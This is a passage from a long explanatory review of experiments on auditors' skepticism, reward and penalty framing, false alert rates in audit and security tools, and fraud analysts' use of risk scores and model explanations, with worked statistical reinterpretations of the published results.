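This is the most encouraging result in the series, but it comes from the wrong group for the purpose. Students had already responded well to a single reward in the second experiment. The harmful reaction appeared in practising auditors, and the third experiment did not test whether a consistent supervisor would reverse it in them. (Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) did study consistent rewards with practising auditors, in combination with different false alert shares.)

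The accounts of the first experiment also differ. According to the university's summary, rewarded auditors were less likely to act on red flags. In the working paper, which describes an experiment with the same number of auditors and the same design, the overall difference was not significant, and rewarded seniors acted slightly more often on minor and moderate flags. The published abstract says, more cautiously, that rewards "can backfire". The working paper's numbers support little more than the claim that one reward made auditors less responsive to severe red flags in one small experiment.

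### Other explanations for the reward's effect

The theory that auditors protect a gain is plausible, but at least three others could produce similar results.

One explanation is that the disappointing evaluation changed seniors' behaviour and the reward did not. Seniors in the comparison group had done extra work, upset a client and received a middling rating for it. They may have investigated the severe flag to earn a better one. This also fits prospect theory, which holds that people who feel they are behind tend to take more risks. The experiment had no group that received no evaluation, so it can't show which group's behaviour changed. If it was the unrewarded group's, "rewards backfire" is a misleading summary, and managers might draw the odd conclusion that middling ratings keep auditors alert.

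Another possible explanation, which the working paper mentions in a footnote, is moral licensing, in which people who have just had proof of their good character feel free to relax. An auditor who has just been recognized for her skepticism might feel that she has done her share. If so, consistent praise should reduce skepticism further by renewing that feeling each time. But students with a consistently supportive supervisor became more skeptical, which is evidence against licensing, at least among students.

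Ordinary incentives could explain the third experiment's result without any theory about gains. When a supervisor always supports costly skepticism, an auditor has less to lose by investigating, and so a lower threshold for doing it. The instructions also made the supervisor's wishes plain, and students in an experiment are used to giving people in authority what they want. The result supports the claim that predictability matters, but it doesn't show whether auditors given a single reward were protecting a gain.

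A better test would compare practising auditors who had received a reward, a middling evaluation or no evaluation yet. It would separately vary whether they had reason to expect the same treatment next time. If the gain explanation is right, only the unexpected reward should make auditors more cautious than the group with no evaluation.

### What hypothetical cases can show

All of these experiments used written cases, which is an advantage for some purposes. In a real audit, nobody can repeat Sam's investigation without the misstatement to see whether his manager rates him lower. In a written case, researchers can vary the outcome and assign the versions at random, so they can be fairly confident that the outcome caused the difference in ratings. Written cases can also reveal behaviour that people would not admit to, since few supervisors would agree that they mark juniors down for doing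 the right thing.

The effects may differ in size in real audits, because no one in these experiments lost an evening, a client or a promotion. Such consequences might make auditors more reluctant to investigate than they were in the experiments, or the prospect of a lawsuit might make them less reluctant. Real audits also include pressures that the cases mostly lacked. Schaefer and Brazel describe a survey by Westermann and colleagues in which auditors said that inspections and reviews of their files increased their skepticism, while tight time budgets and excessive documentation reduced it.

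The studies also cover a narrow range of cases. The replication, the rewards experiment and a related survey of supervisors all concern a manufacturer whose sales grew while its non-financial measures fell. In the two outcome studies, seniors evaluated juniors, so the results provide little evidence of how partners judge managers. The auditors also came across the red flag during their own analysis. In none of the cases described so far did they face a long list of software alerts, most of them harmless, where an auditor could expect one fruitless search after another.

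### Which supervisors reward costly skepticism?

To learn which supervisors auditors can rely on, Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer surveyed 127 auditors from four firms, nearly all of whom had evaluated subordinates. After reading the version of the case in which the junior found nothing, they all rated the junior and then answered questions about themselves.

The best predictor of a generous rating was the supervisor's belief that her own audit partner would think well of her for the junior's work. Supervisors who usually consulted their superiors when they exercised skepticism also gave higher ratings, as did those with more years in auditing. Eleven factors together accounted for 23% of the variation in ratings.

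The partner result suggests that support for skepticism passes down the hierarchy, but cause and effect may partly be reversed, since a supervisor who thinks the junior did well will naturally expect the partner to agree. The survey also asked supervisors whether the junior had been skeptical enough, and their answers averaged 1.05 on a scale where 0 meant "appropriately skeptical" and 5 "overly skeptical". Some of them may therefore have given the junior a low rating because they thought the investigation excessive, although knowing that it found nothing could have made it look excessive.

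The published version, *Who Rewards Appropriate Levels of Professional Skepticism?* (2025), also surveyed 127 supervisors, but its list of predictors is different. NC State University's *How to Build a Team of 'Appropriately Skeptical' Financial Statement Auditors* says the researchers examined 19 variables and found three strongly associated with rewarding skepticism: an ability to suspend judgment, having been rewarded for skepticism oneself, and experience of a workplace that encouraged consultation. The published paper's abstract emphasises the ability to suspend judgment and the expectation that the partner would approve.

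In the working paper, neither a skeptical temperament nor a history of rewards for costly skepticism predicted the ratings. The published analysis looked separately at components of temperament, which may account for part of the change. But with 19 variables, about one would pass the usual 5% test by chance even if none mattered. The findings on consultation and the partner's expected approval are safer, since each appears in the working paper and in one of the accounts of the published article. Firms can also influence both, probably more easily than they can influence temperament.

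### Rewards compared with equal penalties

Auditors face penalties including poor ratings, critical inspections and fines. Hong and Shields (2022), in *How Do Reward Versus Penalty Framed Incentives Affect Diagnostic Performance in Auditing?*, asked whether it matters if an employer describes the same incentive as a reward or a penalty. They recruited 196 people online who were not auditors, for a task that required no knowledge of auditing.

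The participants inspected 100 bags, all labelled as cooling bags, and decided which to test. About half were really heating bags, and these stood for misstatements. Each ball in a heating bag had a 60% chance of being red and a 40% chance of being white, and in a cooling bag the chances were reversed. Every red ball therefore multiplied the odds of a wrong label by 1.5, and every white ball divided them by 1.5:

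odds of a wrong label = 1.5^(red balls − white balls)

A bag with four red balls and two white ones had a 69% chance of being mislabelled (odds of 1.5², or 2.25 to 1). A wasted test and a missed error counted equally against the participant, so the best policy was to test any bag with more red balls than white.

The reward group started with $2 and gained another $2 if at least two-thirds of their decisions were right. The penalty group started with $4 and lost $2 if more than a third were wrong. Both groups received the same final payment for the same performance, but the reward group tested 54.7% of the bags and the penalty group 50.1%.

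Most of the extra tests were wasted on correctly labelled bags, of which the reward group tested 39.4% and the penalty group 33.8%. Hong and Shields conclude that the reward produced more false alarms without better detection. Their figures imply that the reward group caught slightly more of the mislabelled bags, about 71% against 67%, but the difference was not significant. One would expect a small gain in detection and a somewhat larger increase in wasted tests from people who had lowered their threshold for testing but were no better at telling the bags apart.

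Hong and Shields measured that threshold with a formula from signal detection theory:

threshold = −½ × [z(share of bad cases tested) + z(share of good cases tested)]

Here z converts a percentage into the matching point on a normal curve. Zero is neutral, a negative number means the group leaned towards testing, and a positive number means it leaned against testing. The penalty group averaged −0.01 and the reward group −0.16, so the penalty group was closer to the ideal for this task. A lower threshold might be better in an audit, though, because missing a material misstatement usually does far more harm than running an unnecessary test.

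The effect is small and not very secure. Hong and Shields left out 20 participants whose answers contradicted their own risk estimates. Including them raises the p-value for the difference in testing from 0.019 to 0.051, and the difference in wasted tests is no longer significant. The incentive also differed from the one in the experiments on costly skepticism. Hong and Shields paid for correct decisions, so a fruitless test always counted against the participant, however sensible it was. Their result concerns the wording of an incentive and does not show what would happen if a firm began to reward well-founded searches that find nothing.

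### Do experienced auditors learn to avoid false accusations?

If auditors are penalised for fruitless investigations throughout their careers, the most experienced ones should be the most reluctant to suspect a client. In *Improving Experienced Auditors’ Detection of Deception in CEO Narratives*, Hobson, Mayew and colleagues (2017) propose that auditors learn to avoid calling an honest company fraudulent instead of learning to judge as accurately as possible. That mistake hurts the auditor immediately. Catching a real fraud may not bring much thanks either, and they cite evidence that auditors who expose a client's fraud lose the client about half the time.

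Thirty-one auditors took part in the study. They had 24 years' experience on average, and most were current or retired partners and directors. Each read, and in some cases also heard, excerpts from four companies' earnings calls in which chief executives answered analysts' questions. The excerpts came from a pool of ten companies, five of which later restated their results in connection with fraud, a regulator's investigation or a class action. The auditors knew that half of the companies in the pool were fraudulent. For each company they reviewed, they decided whether fraud was likely.

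About half of the auditors, chosen at random, received an extra instruction explaining that people often feel uncomfortable when they lie, and that signs of this discomfort can help reveal deception. Auditors who received the instruction correctly identified 70% of the fraudulent companies, compared with 43% for those who didn't. They were right about 72% of the honest companies, compared with 83% for the other group, but this difference was not significant.

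Hobson and colleagues believe the instruction made it harder for auditors to explain away warning signs they could already notice. Applying the threshold formula to their results partly supports this. The auditors' threshold fell from 0.57 without the instruction, a clear leaning against calling fraud, to 0.03 with it, which is almost neutral. Their ability to tell the two kinds of company apart also improved, but by less, with the gap between the two z values growing from 0.78 to 1.11.

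There is also some evidence that the instruction did more than make the auditors generally suspicious. With it, they wrote longer descriptions of the red flags at fraudulent companies (361 characters on average, against 255), although this difference was only marginally significant. Their notes on honest companies stayed the same length. They were also better at picking out the sentences that related to the fraud.

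Half of the companies in the experiment were fraudulent, far more than normal. If 1% were fraudulent and the auditors' accuracy stayed the same, about 2.5% of their accusations would be correct, with or without the instruction. With the instruction, they would catch 70% of the frauds instead of 43%, but they would also wrongly suspect 28% of honest companies instead of 17%. That might be worthwhile if an accusation led only to a few extra tests, but not if it led to a confrontation with the client's chief executive.

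The experiment shows that experienced auditors leaned towards the innocent explanation even when they knew that half of the companies were guilty. It does not show that they learned to do this during their careers, because it did not compare them with beginners. Decades of auditing mostly honest companies could also produce this habit, even if nobody was punished for a false alarm. The difference between auditors and students in the second rewards experiment is more direct evidence of learning, but students differ from auditors in many ways besides never having been criticised by a manager for the hours they spent on an audit.

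## Do frequent false alarms make reviewers dismiss alerts?

Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020), in *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, tested how practising auditors respond to red flags from a data analytics tool. They varied how often the tool raised false alerts and whether the auditors could count on a reward for skepticism.

Skepticism in this experiment means taking a red flag seriously rather than dismissing it. The auditors were less skeptical when false alerts were more frequent. Consistent rewards made them significantly more skeptical when false alerts were less frequent, but made no detectable difference when false alerts were more frequent and another investigation was unlikely to find a misstatement. The abstract gives the direction of these effects but not their size.

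Later accounts of the result vary. In Virginia Tech's *Dr. Kimberly Walker Receives CAQ Research Funding* (2021), Walker, one of the four researchers, repeated that rewards did not help when the tool gave very many false alerts. Barr-Pulliam, Brown-Liburd and Munoko (2022), in *The effects of person-specific, task, and environmental factors on digital transformation*, wrote that consistent rewards can mitigate the harm from false alerts, but left out this limit. A firm that read only the 2022 summary might start a reward scheme without reducing a tool's very high rate of false alerts.

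McCallen (2024), another of the researchers, listed the paper as under second-round review at *Contemporary Accounting Research*. Brazel wrote in a more recent curriculum vitae that the team was preparing a third submission. Reviewers often ask for new data or analyses, so the final version may differ from the one other researchers have cited since 2020.

### Was it a mistake to dismiss the alerts?

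Reviewers should, up to a point, take an alert less seriously when it comes from a tool whose alerts are more often false. Suppose an auditor notices a detail that is nine times as common in misstated accounts as in sound ones. If half of the tool's alerts are genuine, that detail raises the chance of a misstatement to 90%. If one alert in ten is genuine, it raises the chance only to 50%, and if one in twenty is, to 32%. Two auditors using different tools could therefore read the same evidence equally carefully and correctly reach different conclusions.

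Cost-benefit reasoning can also explain why the rewards stopped working. In the earlier example, a dependable $100 reward lowered the audit senior's threshold for investigating from 40% to 20%. The reward changes her decision only if between 20% and 40% of the tool's alerts are genuine. If the share is lower, she dismisses the alerts even with the reward, and if it is higher, she investigates them even without it.

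Barr-Pulliam and colleagues may have found the lower end of a range of tool accuracy within which rewards help. According to Virginia Tech, they planned to test next whether auditors need rewards less when false alerts are very rare, which would be the upper end. It is also possible that the rewards helped a little with the noisier tool but the experiment was too small to detect it.

The dismissals were mistakes for the firm but not for the senior. With the amounts used earlier, the firm loses $231 on average each time she dismisses an alert that has a 4.3% chance of being genuine, while she saves about $78, even after giving up the $100 reward.

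A larger reward would help show whether auditors dismiss alerts because they weigh the costs or for other reasons. If real auditors still dismissed alerts when the firm covered nearly all their costs, cost could not be the main reason. They might have decided that the tool was useless, or stopped reading its alerts properly.

### Responding to the share of alarms that are true

Ergonomics researchers studied unreliable alarms long before accountants did. In *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, Layman and Roden (2023) describe several experiments in which researchers told people that an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. People responded to roughly that share of the alarms, a pattern called probability matching.

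Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are true is a poor strategy when nothing distinguishes a true alarm from a false one. If 75% of alarms are true, a person who answers a random 75% of them will make the correct decision 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25), but she would be correct 75% of the time if she answered them all. If 25% of alarms are true, matching again makes her correct 62.5% of the time, but she would be correct 75% of the time if she ignored them all.

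Those figures treat both kinds of error as equally bad. If ignoring a real fire is much worse than a wasted trip to the control panel, she should answer every alarm from the less reliable system too. However bad each error is, answering some alarms and ignoring others at random is never better than both answering them all and ignoring them all, though it does equally well when those two policies are equally good.

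Layman and Roden cite experiments in which operators who could not confirm whether alarms were accurate tended to answer all of them or none. Layman and Roden describe this as choosing efficiency over accuracy. That seems a little harsh, because an operator who cannot tell true alarms from false ones does best with one of these two responses, though she may choose the wrong one.

When operators could check an alarm, they checked more often and took longer to respond if they knew that the system was unreliable. In the audit experiment, however, more false alerts led to less skepticism. These results are compatible because responding means different things in the two settings. A machine operator who trusts an alarm may shut something down without looking further, so distrust leads her to look, whereas auditors investigate the alerts they trust and close the ones they don't. Distrust can therefore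 increase scrutiny in a control room and reduce it in an audit, particularly if checking a gauge takes seconds and an audit investigation takes days.

### Missing what is rare

People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare than when it is common, even if it looks the same, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Speed, Wheeler and colleagues (2021) studied this effect at Sandia National Laboratories in *Characterizing Human Performance*. Each participant completed 1,000 trials in about two hours, searching for a perfect T among Ls. The T was present in 500 trials for some participants, in 100 or 10 for others, and only in the last trial for the rest.

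As the Ts became rarer, participants became more inclined to answer that no T was present. Speed and colleagues also cite laboratory research in which targets appeared in as few as 0.078% of trials, or about one in 1,300, and people detected fewer than 27% of them. Some real searches involve much rarer targets, such as the guns that American airport screeners found in 0.0005% of bags in 2018, or one in 200,000.

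A lean towards "nothing there" is partly justified. Someone who wants to keep the total cost of her errors low should report a target only if what she sees is at least *k* times as likely when a target is present as when it is absent:

k = (share without a target × cost of a false alarm) ÷ (share with a target × cost of a miss)

If half of the trials contain a target and both errors are equally bad, *k* is 1. If only 1% contain a target, *k* rises to 99, and she should report one only when the evidence is very strong. But if a miss is also 99 times as bad as a false alarm, *k* falls back to 1. A bias against reporting rare targets is therefore sensible in a letter game but dangerous at an airport, where missing a gun is much worse than searching a bag needlessly. People may carry the bias from the game to the airport, because they see all day that targets are rare but almost never experience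 the consequences of a miss.

This is hard to show with realistic tasks. Speed and colleagues ran a second experiment with simulated videos of a fenced site, where weather, birds and other animals kept setting off the alarms. They wanted professional guards but could recruit only from Sandia's general staff, and 12 people took part. The attackers were too easy to spot. The participants' bias still moved in the expected direction, but this result adds little to the letter experiment.

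Unlike airport bags, alerts reach the reviewer after software has removed most of the harmless items, so genuine cases are less rare among them. In the earlier ledger example, one entry in 1,000 was misstated, but one alert in 23 was genuine even at the looser setting. Reviewers may therefore be better placed with a noisy tool than if they had to search the whole ledger. The prevalence effect applies most strongly to tools whose alerts are almost never genuine, like those at the supercomputing centre, where 0.01% of the sorted alerts came from successful attacks.

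Layman and Roden summarise a 2018 experiment in which Sawyer and Hancock asked people to look for phishing emails, which trick the reader into giving away passwords or money. As the share of phishing emails fell, people's ability to detect them declined logarithmically, dropping by about the same amount each time the share halved. Layman and Roden add that the effect appeared only when 99% of the emails were harmless, which does not fit easily with a steady logarithmic decline. In either case, the evidence for harm to detection is strongest when genuine cases are very rare.

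### Fifty suspicious logins

Axelsson conjectured that security staff would ignore a system if most of its alarms were false, and others repeated the concern without testing it. Layman and Roden tested it in 2019 with 52 volunteers from computing email lists, a university's security office and two computer security courses. Volunteers received a gift card raffle entry or course credit, regardless of their performance.

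Each volunteer played a junior analyst who had to decide which alerts to escalate to a senior colleague. All the alerts concerned "impossible travel", in which the same user logs in from two cities in less time than it takes to travel between them. One genuine alert showed logins from Seattle and Moscow less than two hours apart, both through ordinary internet providers. A similar alert for Miami and London was false, because the Miami connection came from a mobile phone. A phone taken abroad may connect through its home country, so the owner could have been in London for both logins.

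A "Security Playbook" gave typical travel times and explained how to interpret phones, servers and private networks. The researchers did not tell the volunteers how reliable the system was. The playbook warned only that a few, many or all of the alerts might be false (Roden and Layman, 2020, *Cry Wolf*). The volunteers received no feedback once the main task began, as is common in real security work.

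Each person judged 50 alerts, plus two that tested whether they were paying attention. The researchers excluded one person who failed this test. Half of the alerts were false in one group, which had 25 people after the exclusion, and 86% were false in the other, which had 26.

| | 50% false | 86% false |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine alerts | 25 | 7 |
| False alerts | 25 | 43 |
| Median sensitivity | 0.83 | 0.86 |
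| Mean sensitivity | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| Median precision | 0.80 | 0.33 |
| Mean precision | 0.80 | 0.42 |
| Mean share of decisions that were correct | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Median time (minutes) | 13.4 | 18.8 |

The typical person in both groups caught about 85% of the genuine alerts, and the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. In the group with more false alerts, a much smaller share of the alerts people escalated were genuine, and they took about 40% longer. Layman and Roden conclude that reducing the false alert share to 50% would make analysts substantially more accurate.

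But precision would have fallen even if both groups had judged the alerts equally well. On average, people in the first group escalated 78% of the genuine alerts and judged 75% of all their alerts correctly, so they must have escalated about 28% of the harmless ones. At the same rates, they would have escalated 5.5 of the second group's seven genuine alerts and 12 of its 43 harmless ones, giving a precision of 5.5 ÷ 17.5, or 0.31. The same calculation with medians gives 0.39. The second group's actual median precision was 0.33, which is between the two estimates.

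The mean figures suggest that the second group was, if anything, less inclined to escalate a given alert. It wrongly escalated about 23% of the harmless alerts, compared with 28% in the first group, and its mean sensitivity was also lower. On the threshold measure that Hong and Shields used, where zero is neutral and positive numbers mean leaning towards dismissal, the first group scored about −0.09 and the second about 0.12. The two groups were similarly able to tell genuine alerts from harmless ones (the gap between the z values was 1.4 for the first group and 1.2 for the second). These are rough reconstructions from rounded averages, but they show a small shift towards dismissal and no clear loss of skill.

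Layman and Roden offer two other explanations for the lower precision. People who saw more genuine alerts may have become better at recognising harmless ones, or people who saw few may have escalated doubtful cases to be safe. One volunteer in the second group saw only a few clear threats but "escalated many more than that so that a threat would not go unnoticed". Both explanations are plausible for individuals, but the group results can be explained without them.

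### How much the login experiment can rule out

False alerts may have harmed detection even though the medians were similar. Mean sensitivity was 9 percentage points lower in the second group, with a rough 95% confidence interval from 21 points lower to 3 points higher. Each person in that group had only seven genuine alerts to find, so a single miss lowered that person's sensitivity by 14 points.

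The choice of alerts could also have affected the results. The researchers picked the alerts for each group at random from a larger set, but everyone in a group saw the same ones. The seven genuine alerts in the second group could have hidden a real decline in attention if they happened to be easy, or created the appearance of one if they were hard. To address this, the experiment would need several different sets of alerts for each group, because additional volunteers would still see the same alerts.

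The results also conflict less with Sawyer and Hancock's than they seem to. In Layman and Roden's experiment, the share of genuine alerts fell from 50% to 14%. If detection declines logarithmically as that share falls, this change would produce only about a third of the decline expected between 50% and 1%. An experiment with 51 people could easily miss an effect of that size.

The extra time is harder to explain, because both groups had the same number of alerts. The first group spent an average of 15.6 seconds on each alert, and the second spent 21.4. The second group may have begun to distrust the system and checked it more carefully, as operators did in the older alarm experiments. But harmless alerts might simply take longer to judge, because reviewers have to work out that a phone or a private network explains the strange locations. This would account for the whole difference only if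 harmless alerts took about 24 seconds each and genuine ones less than 8. Layman and Roden say that someone still needs to compare the times for harmless and genuine alerts, and they have published the data.

The volunteers did not rush through the remaining alerts after a run of false ones, which is some evidence against the idea that people quickly stop trying. But they had unusually little reason to stop, because the task was short and had no time limit, and escalating an alert had no downside for them.

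### A quieter security centre

Rosso, Campobasso and colleagues (2020) studied a setting closer to a real workplace. Their paper, *SAIBERSOC*, describes a method for testing a security operations centre by planting artificial attacks in its network traffic and checking whether the analysts report them. They tried it with 124 master's students, who worked in 63 small groups on a copy of the system that monitors a university department.

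About half of the groups used the software's default rules. For the others, the researchers switched off 2,753 of the 19,731 active rules, or 14%. The disabled rules flagged activity this university had no interest in policing, such as the use of chat programs and Tor, a network that hides users' identities. Most of their alerts would have been benign triggers, as defined earlier. The change didn't affect any alert connected with the planted attacks, so all the groups had the same evidence of those attacks.

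The researchers planted two attacks during a 50-minute session. One imitated Mirai, malicious software that takes over poorly protected devices, and set off several high-priority alerts. The other exploited a weakness in Exim, an email server program, and set off only one.

In the quieter centre, 71% of groups reported at least one attack, compared with 57% in the noisier one. Reporting of the Mirai attack did not clearly differ between the centres, but the odds of reporting the Exim attack were about three times as high in the quieter centre, and the odds of reporting both were over eight times as high. The extra alerts seem to have reduced reporting most when an attack triggered only one alert.

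The eightfold figure is uncertain because it rests on few successes. The published counts imply that about seven groups found both attacks in the quieter centre and only one did in the noisier centre, so two more successes in the noisier centre would have made the ratio much smaller. When the researchers looked only at groups that had found at least one attack, the difference was no longer significant at the usual level (p = 0.09). They suggest that strong groups may find both attacks whatever the settings.

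Students in the noisier centre also reported fewer incidents overall, 73 against 89, although they had more alerts to choose from. Most reports in both centres concerned something other than the planted attacks. The lower number of reports looks a little like the loss of skepticism in the audit experiment, but it could also mean that the students spent longer sorting through irrelevant alerts and had less time to investigate.

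That second possibility makes the experiment hard to compare with Layman and Roden's. They kept the number of alerts at 50 and changed only how many were false. Rosso and colleagues removed harmless alerts, which shortened the list and also lowered the share of false alerts. A student with 50 minutes might miss the Exim alert because she no longer trusted the alerts, or because she never got to it. Persuading staff to take alerts more seriously would help only in the first case.

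The experiment also doesn't show how many fewer alerts the quieter centre had. The 14% refers to rules, and one rule can fire thousands of times while another never fires. Rosso and colleagues didn't need to know the share of false alerts, because they were testing whether their method could detect a small change in a centre's settings.

### Why the results differ

The most important difference between these experiments is probably how much investigating burdens the reviewer. Layman and Roden's volunteers could escalate a doubtful alert with one click and leave the work to an imaginary colleague. The students in the security centre faced no penalty for a wrong report, and they earned extra credit for attending and correctly identifying at least one attacker. Auditors carry much more of the burden of a search themselves, and more false alerts mean more work for each misstatement found, so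 it isn't surprising that practising auditors showed the clearest loss of skepticism.

Rosso and colleagues also told the students that there would be at least one attack, so they had good reason to expect one even after a long run of harmless alerts. Auditors have no such guarantee, and on many audits there will be no fraud at all. Brazel told NC State that supervisors should expect several innocent explanations for every investigation that uncovers fraud.

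How people respond to alerts also depends on what they know about the tool. In the experiments on probability matching, researchers told people exactly how reliable the alarm was. Layman and Roden's volunteers had to work it out from the playbook, and some may never have realised that most of their alerts were false, so they could not have adjusted for it. The wording could also affect how people respond. McCallen, Brazel and two colleagues have been testing whether auditors respond differently when they learn a tool's rate of false positives instead of its "hit rate". If 80% of a tool's alerts are false, its hit rate is 20%, so an auditor who considered only the numbers would treat the two descriptions alike.

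Reviewers often learn how reliable a tool is from their own cases, and this can mislead them. An auditor who investigates an alert finds out whether it was genuine, but she may never know if she dismisses it. Suppose 4.3% of a tool's alerts are genuine and she investigates ten. There is a 64% chance that all ten will be false alarms, and she could reasonably conclude that the tool never finds anything. If she then stops investigating, she will see no evidence to change her mind. After 50 investigations, the chance of having found nothing falls to 11%, but few auditors would continue that long.

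This one-sided learning would make frequent false alerts worse than the cost-benefit model suggests, because the reviewer would underestimate the chance that the next alert was genuine. None of these experiments tested it. Layman and Roden gave no feedback in the main task, and Rosso and colleagues collected the students' reports only at the end.

Seeing genuine cases may also improve judgment, since people who rarely see one may not learn what it looks like. Layman and Roden describe a 2012 experiment by Dutt and colleagues, who trained one group on alerts of which 52% were true threats and another on alerts of which 12% were. Both groups then judged a set in which 32% were true. The group that had trained on more threats caught more of the real ones and raised fewer false alarms. Because both groups took the same final test, base-rate arithmetic cannot explain this difference, although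 it can explain the fall in precision among Layman and Roden's own volunteers.

Speed and colleagues point out a drawback to eliminating false alarms with better software. If a system raised an alarm only during a real attack, a guard might never see one, so he wouldn't become cynical about alarms but would also get no practice in responding to them.

### Is alert fatigue a separate effect?

Reviewers might dismiss alerts because most are false, genuine ones are rare, the list is too long, or investigating takes a lot of effort. Alert fatigue would be an additional effect that builds up as a person handles more alerts. These experiments provide surprisingly little direct evidence for it.

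Layman and Roden asked their volunteers to complete the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about how demanding a task feels. The two groups did not differ significantly on any of its six scales, including effort and frustration. Average frustration was slightly lower in the group with more false alerts (3.0 compared with 3.8). Sawyer and Hancock also found no difference in workload.

These are weak tests, because every volunteer in the login experiment finished in under an hour. A bank investigator or security analyst may handle alerts all day for years, and Layman and Roden cite earlier research that links the high volume of data and the work of investigating false alarms to burnout, fatigue and frustration. But people in those jobs are also under pressure for other reasons, so it is hard to know how much of their exhaustion comes from false alerts. Auditors face a similar problem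 in the busy season, when most clients need their accounts checked at once. Brazel lists a study of busy-season fatigue and skepticism among his unpublished work.

In the login experiment, the volunteers made decisions faster as the session went on. Layman and Roden suggest that they had either learned how to judge the alerts or grown tired. Comparing accuracy could help distinguish the two, because the volunteers saw the alerts in random order, so the same alert came early for some people and late for others. Less accurate judgments of an alert when it came late would point to fatigue, while faster judgments that were just as accurate would probably mean the volunteers had learned.

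## How do risk scores, explanations and house rules affect fraud analysts?

Fraud analysts rarely work from an alert alone. They may also see a risk score and the software's reasons for it, and their employer has rules about what to do next. Two linked experiments tested scores and explanations on the same three professional analysts, who review payments for the online merchant described earlier. The experiments reached opposite conclusions about whether a score makes decisions more accurate.

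### Three analysts and a risk score

In *How can I choose an explainer?* (2021), Jesus, Bento and colleagues asked the analysts to approve or reject real payments from November 2019. All the payments had scores in the middle band that goes to human review. The merchant had since identified each one as fraudulent or genuine, and about half were fraudulent.

The experiment had three stages, and the analysts reviewed different payments in each. In the first stage they saw only each payment's details and history. In the second they also saw the score, and in the third an explanation was added. The explanation listed the six facts that had moved the score most, in red if they raised it and green if they lowered it. The researchers compared LIME, SHAP and TreeInterpreter, three common methods of producing such lists.

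| What the analysts saw | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Seconds per decision | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 62.0% | 35.9% | 15.7% | 59.5 | 0.41 |
| Data and score | 51.0% | 25.0% | 19.6% | 44.6 | −0.02 |
| Data, score and LIME | 58.6% | 27.0% | 10.1% | 50.3 | 0.53 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 56.5% | 25.6% | 12.7% | 43.0 | 0.30 |
| Data, score and SHAP | 59.7% | 31.1% | 12.0% | 45.7 | 0.15 |

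With the score, the analysts decided 15 seconds faster but were barely more accurate than chance. The drop in accuracy had a p-value of 0.08, which the researchers counted as significant because they had set the threshold at 10%.

Part of the drop in accuracy comes from the mix of payments. The published percentages imply that 92 of the 200 payments in the first stage were fraudulent, compared with 104 of 196 in the second. The analysts approved about three-quarters of the payments in both stages, so their accuracy would be higher in the first stage, which had more genuine payments. If fraudulent and genuine payments are weighted equally, accuracy was 60% without the score and 53% with it. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from a gain of about 1 percentage point with the score to a loss of about 16.

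The agreement column uses Fleiss' kappa, which measures how far several people agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. Correcting for chance matters here because people who approve most payments will often agree by accident. If each analyst approved a random 77% of payments, any two would agree on about 65% (0.77² + 0.23²). In the experiment, pairs of analysts agreed on 76.7% of payments without the score and 63.3% with it, so their agreement fell to roughly the level of chance.

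The fall in agreement comes from the small set of payments that all three analysts reviewed, about an eighth of each stage. The percentages would fit a set of 20 payments, with the analysts unanimous on 13 without the score and 9 with it. Jesus and colleagues suspected that the set was too small. If the fall was real, it is hard to attribute to automation bias, since three people following the same score should have agreed more.

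Explanations seemed to recover most of the lost accuracy, but none of the three methods differed significantly from the score alone. The methods also explained the same score quite differently, with LIME and TreeInterpreter sharing on average only 23.5% of the facts they listed for a given payment. One fact appeared in 90% of LIME's explanations, which may be why the analysts rated LIME lowest for helping them decide quickly.

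### Repeating the experiment at the real fraud rate

Amarasinghe and colleagues thought the first experiment differed too much from the analysts' real work. Only about 15% of the payments the analysts normally review are fraudulent, and people used to that rate may judge badly when it is 50%. Analysts can also normally escalate a doubtful payment. Measuring accuracy also gives a missed $2,000 fraud the same weight as a wrongly rejected $20 sale.

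The second experiment used the real fraud rate, allowed escalation and raised the number of payments to 500 for each condition. It also added two kinds of sham explanation. One listed random facts from those the software uses, and the other listed irrelevant facts, such as the seconds on the payment's timestamp or the number of letters in an email address. If real explanations improved decisions only because they made analysts stop and think, the sham ones should have worked just as well.

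To measure the money lost through wrong decisions, the researchers used the costs given earlier, $300 for approving a $100 fraud and $80 for rejecting a genuine $100 payment. They compared the total with what the merchant would earn from perfect decisions. Each genuine customer is worth four times the payment, because the researchers expected three times its value in future business:

money lost = (3 × value of frauds approved + 0.8 × value of genuine payments rejected) ÷ (4 × value of all genuine payments)

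Suppose an analyst reviews 100 payments of $100 each, of which 15 are fraudulent. She approves 8 frauds, which cost $300 each, and rejects 10 genuine payments, which cost $80 each. Perfect decisions would have earned $34,000, so her mistakes lose 9.4% of that. A colleague approves 10 frauds but rejects only 4 genuine payments. He is right 86% of the time and she is right 82% of the time, but he loses slightly more money, 9.8%. Approving every payment would be right 85% of the time and lose 13.2%.

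| What the analysts saw | Money lost | Accuracy | Sensitivity | False positive rate | Escalated | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 76.6% | 48.6% | 18.7% | 5.9% | 79.2 |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 82.2% | 49.3% | 12.0% | 2.2% | 51.3 |
| Score and SHAP | 9.7% | 81.9% | 38.4% | 10.6% | 3.2% | 67.3 |
| Score and TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 80.9% | 40.5% | 12.1% | 2.8% | 65.6 |
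| Score and LIME | 11.6% | 83.2% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.6% | 57.7 |
| Score and random facts | 9.0% | 82.7% | 38.7% | 10.0% | 1.2% | 56.3 |
| Score and irrelevant facts | 9.7% | 81.2% | 29.9% | 9.5% | 1.6% | 62.2 |

This time the score made the analysts more accurate (p = 0.03). They rejected fewer genuine payments and caught about the same share of frauds. But rejecting a genuine payment costs less than missing a fraud, and the money lost did not differ significantly between any of the conditions, even when the researchers tried other plausible costs.

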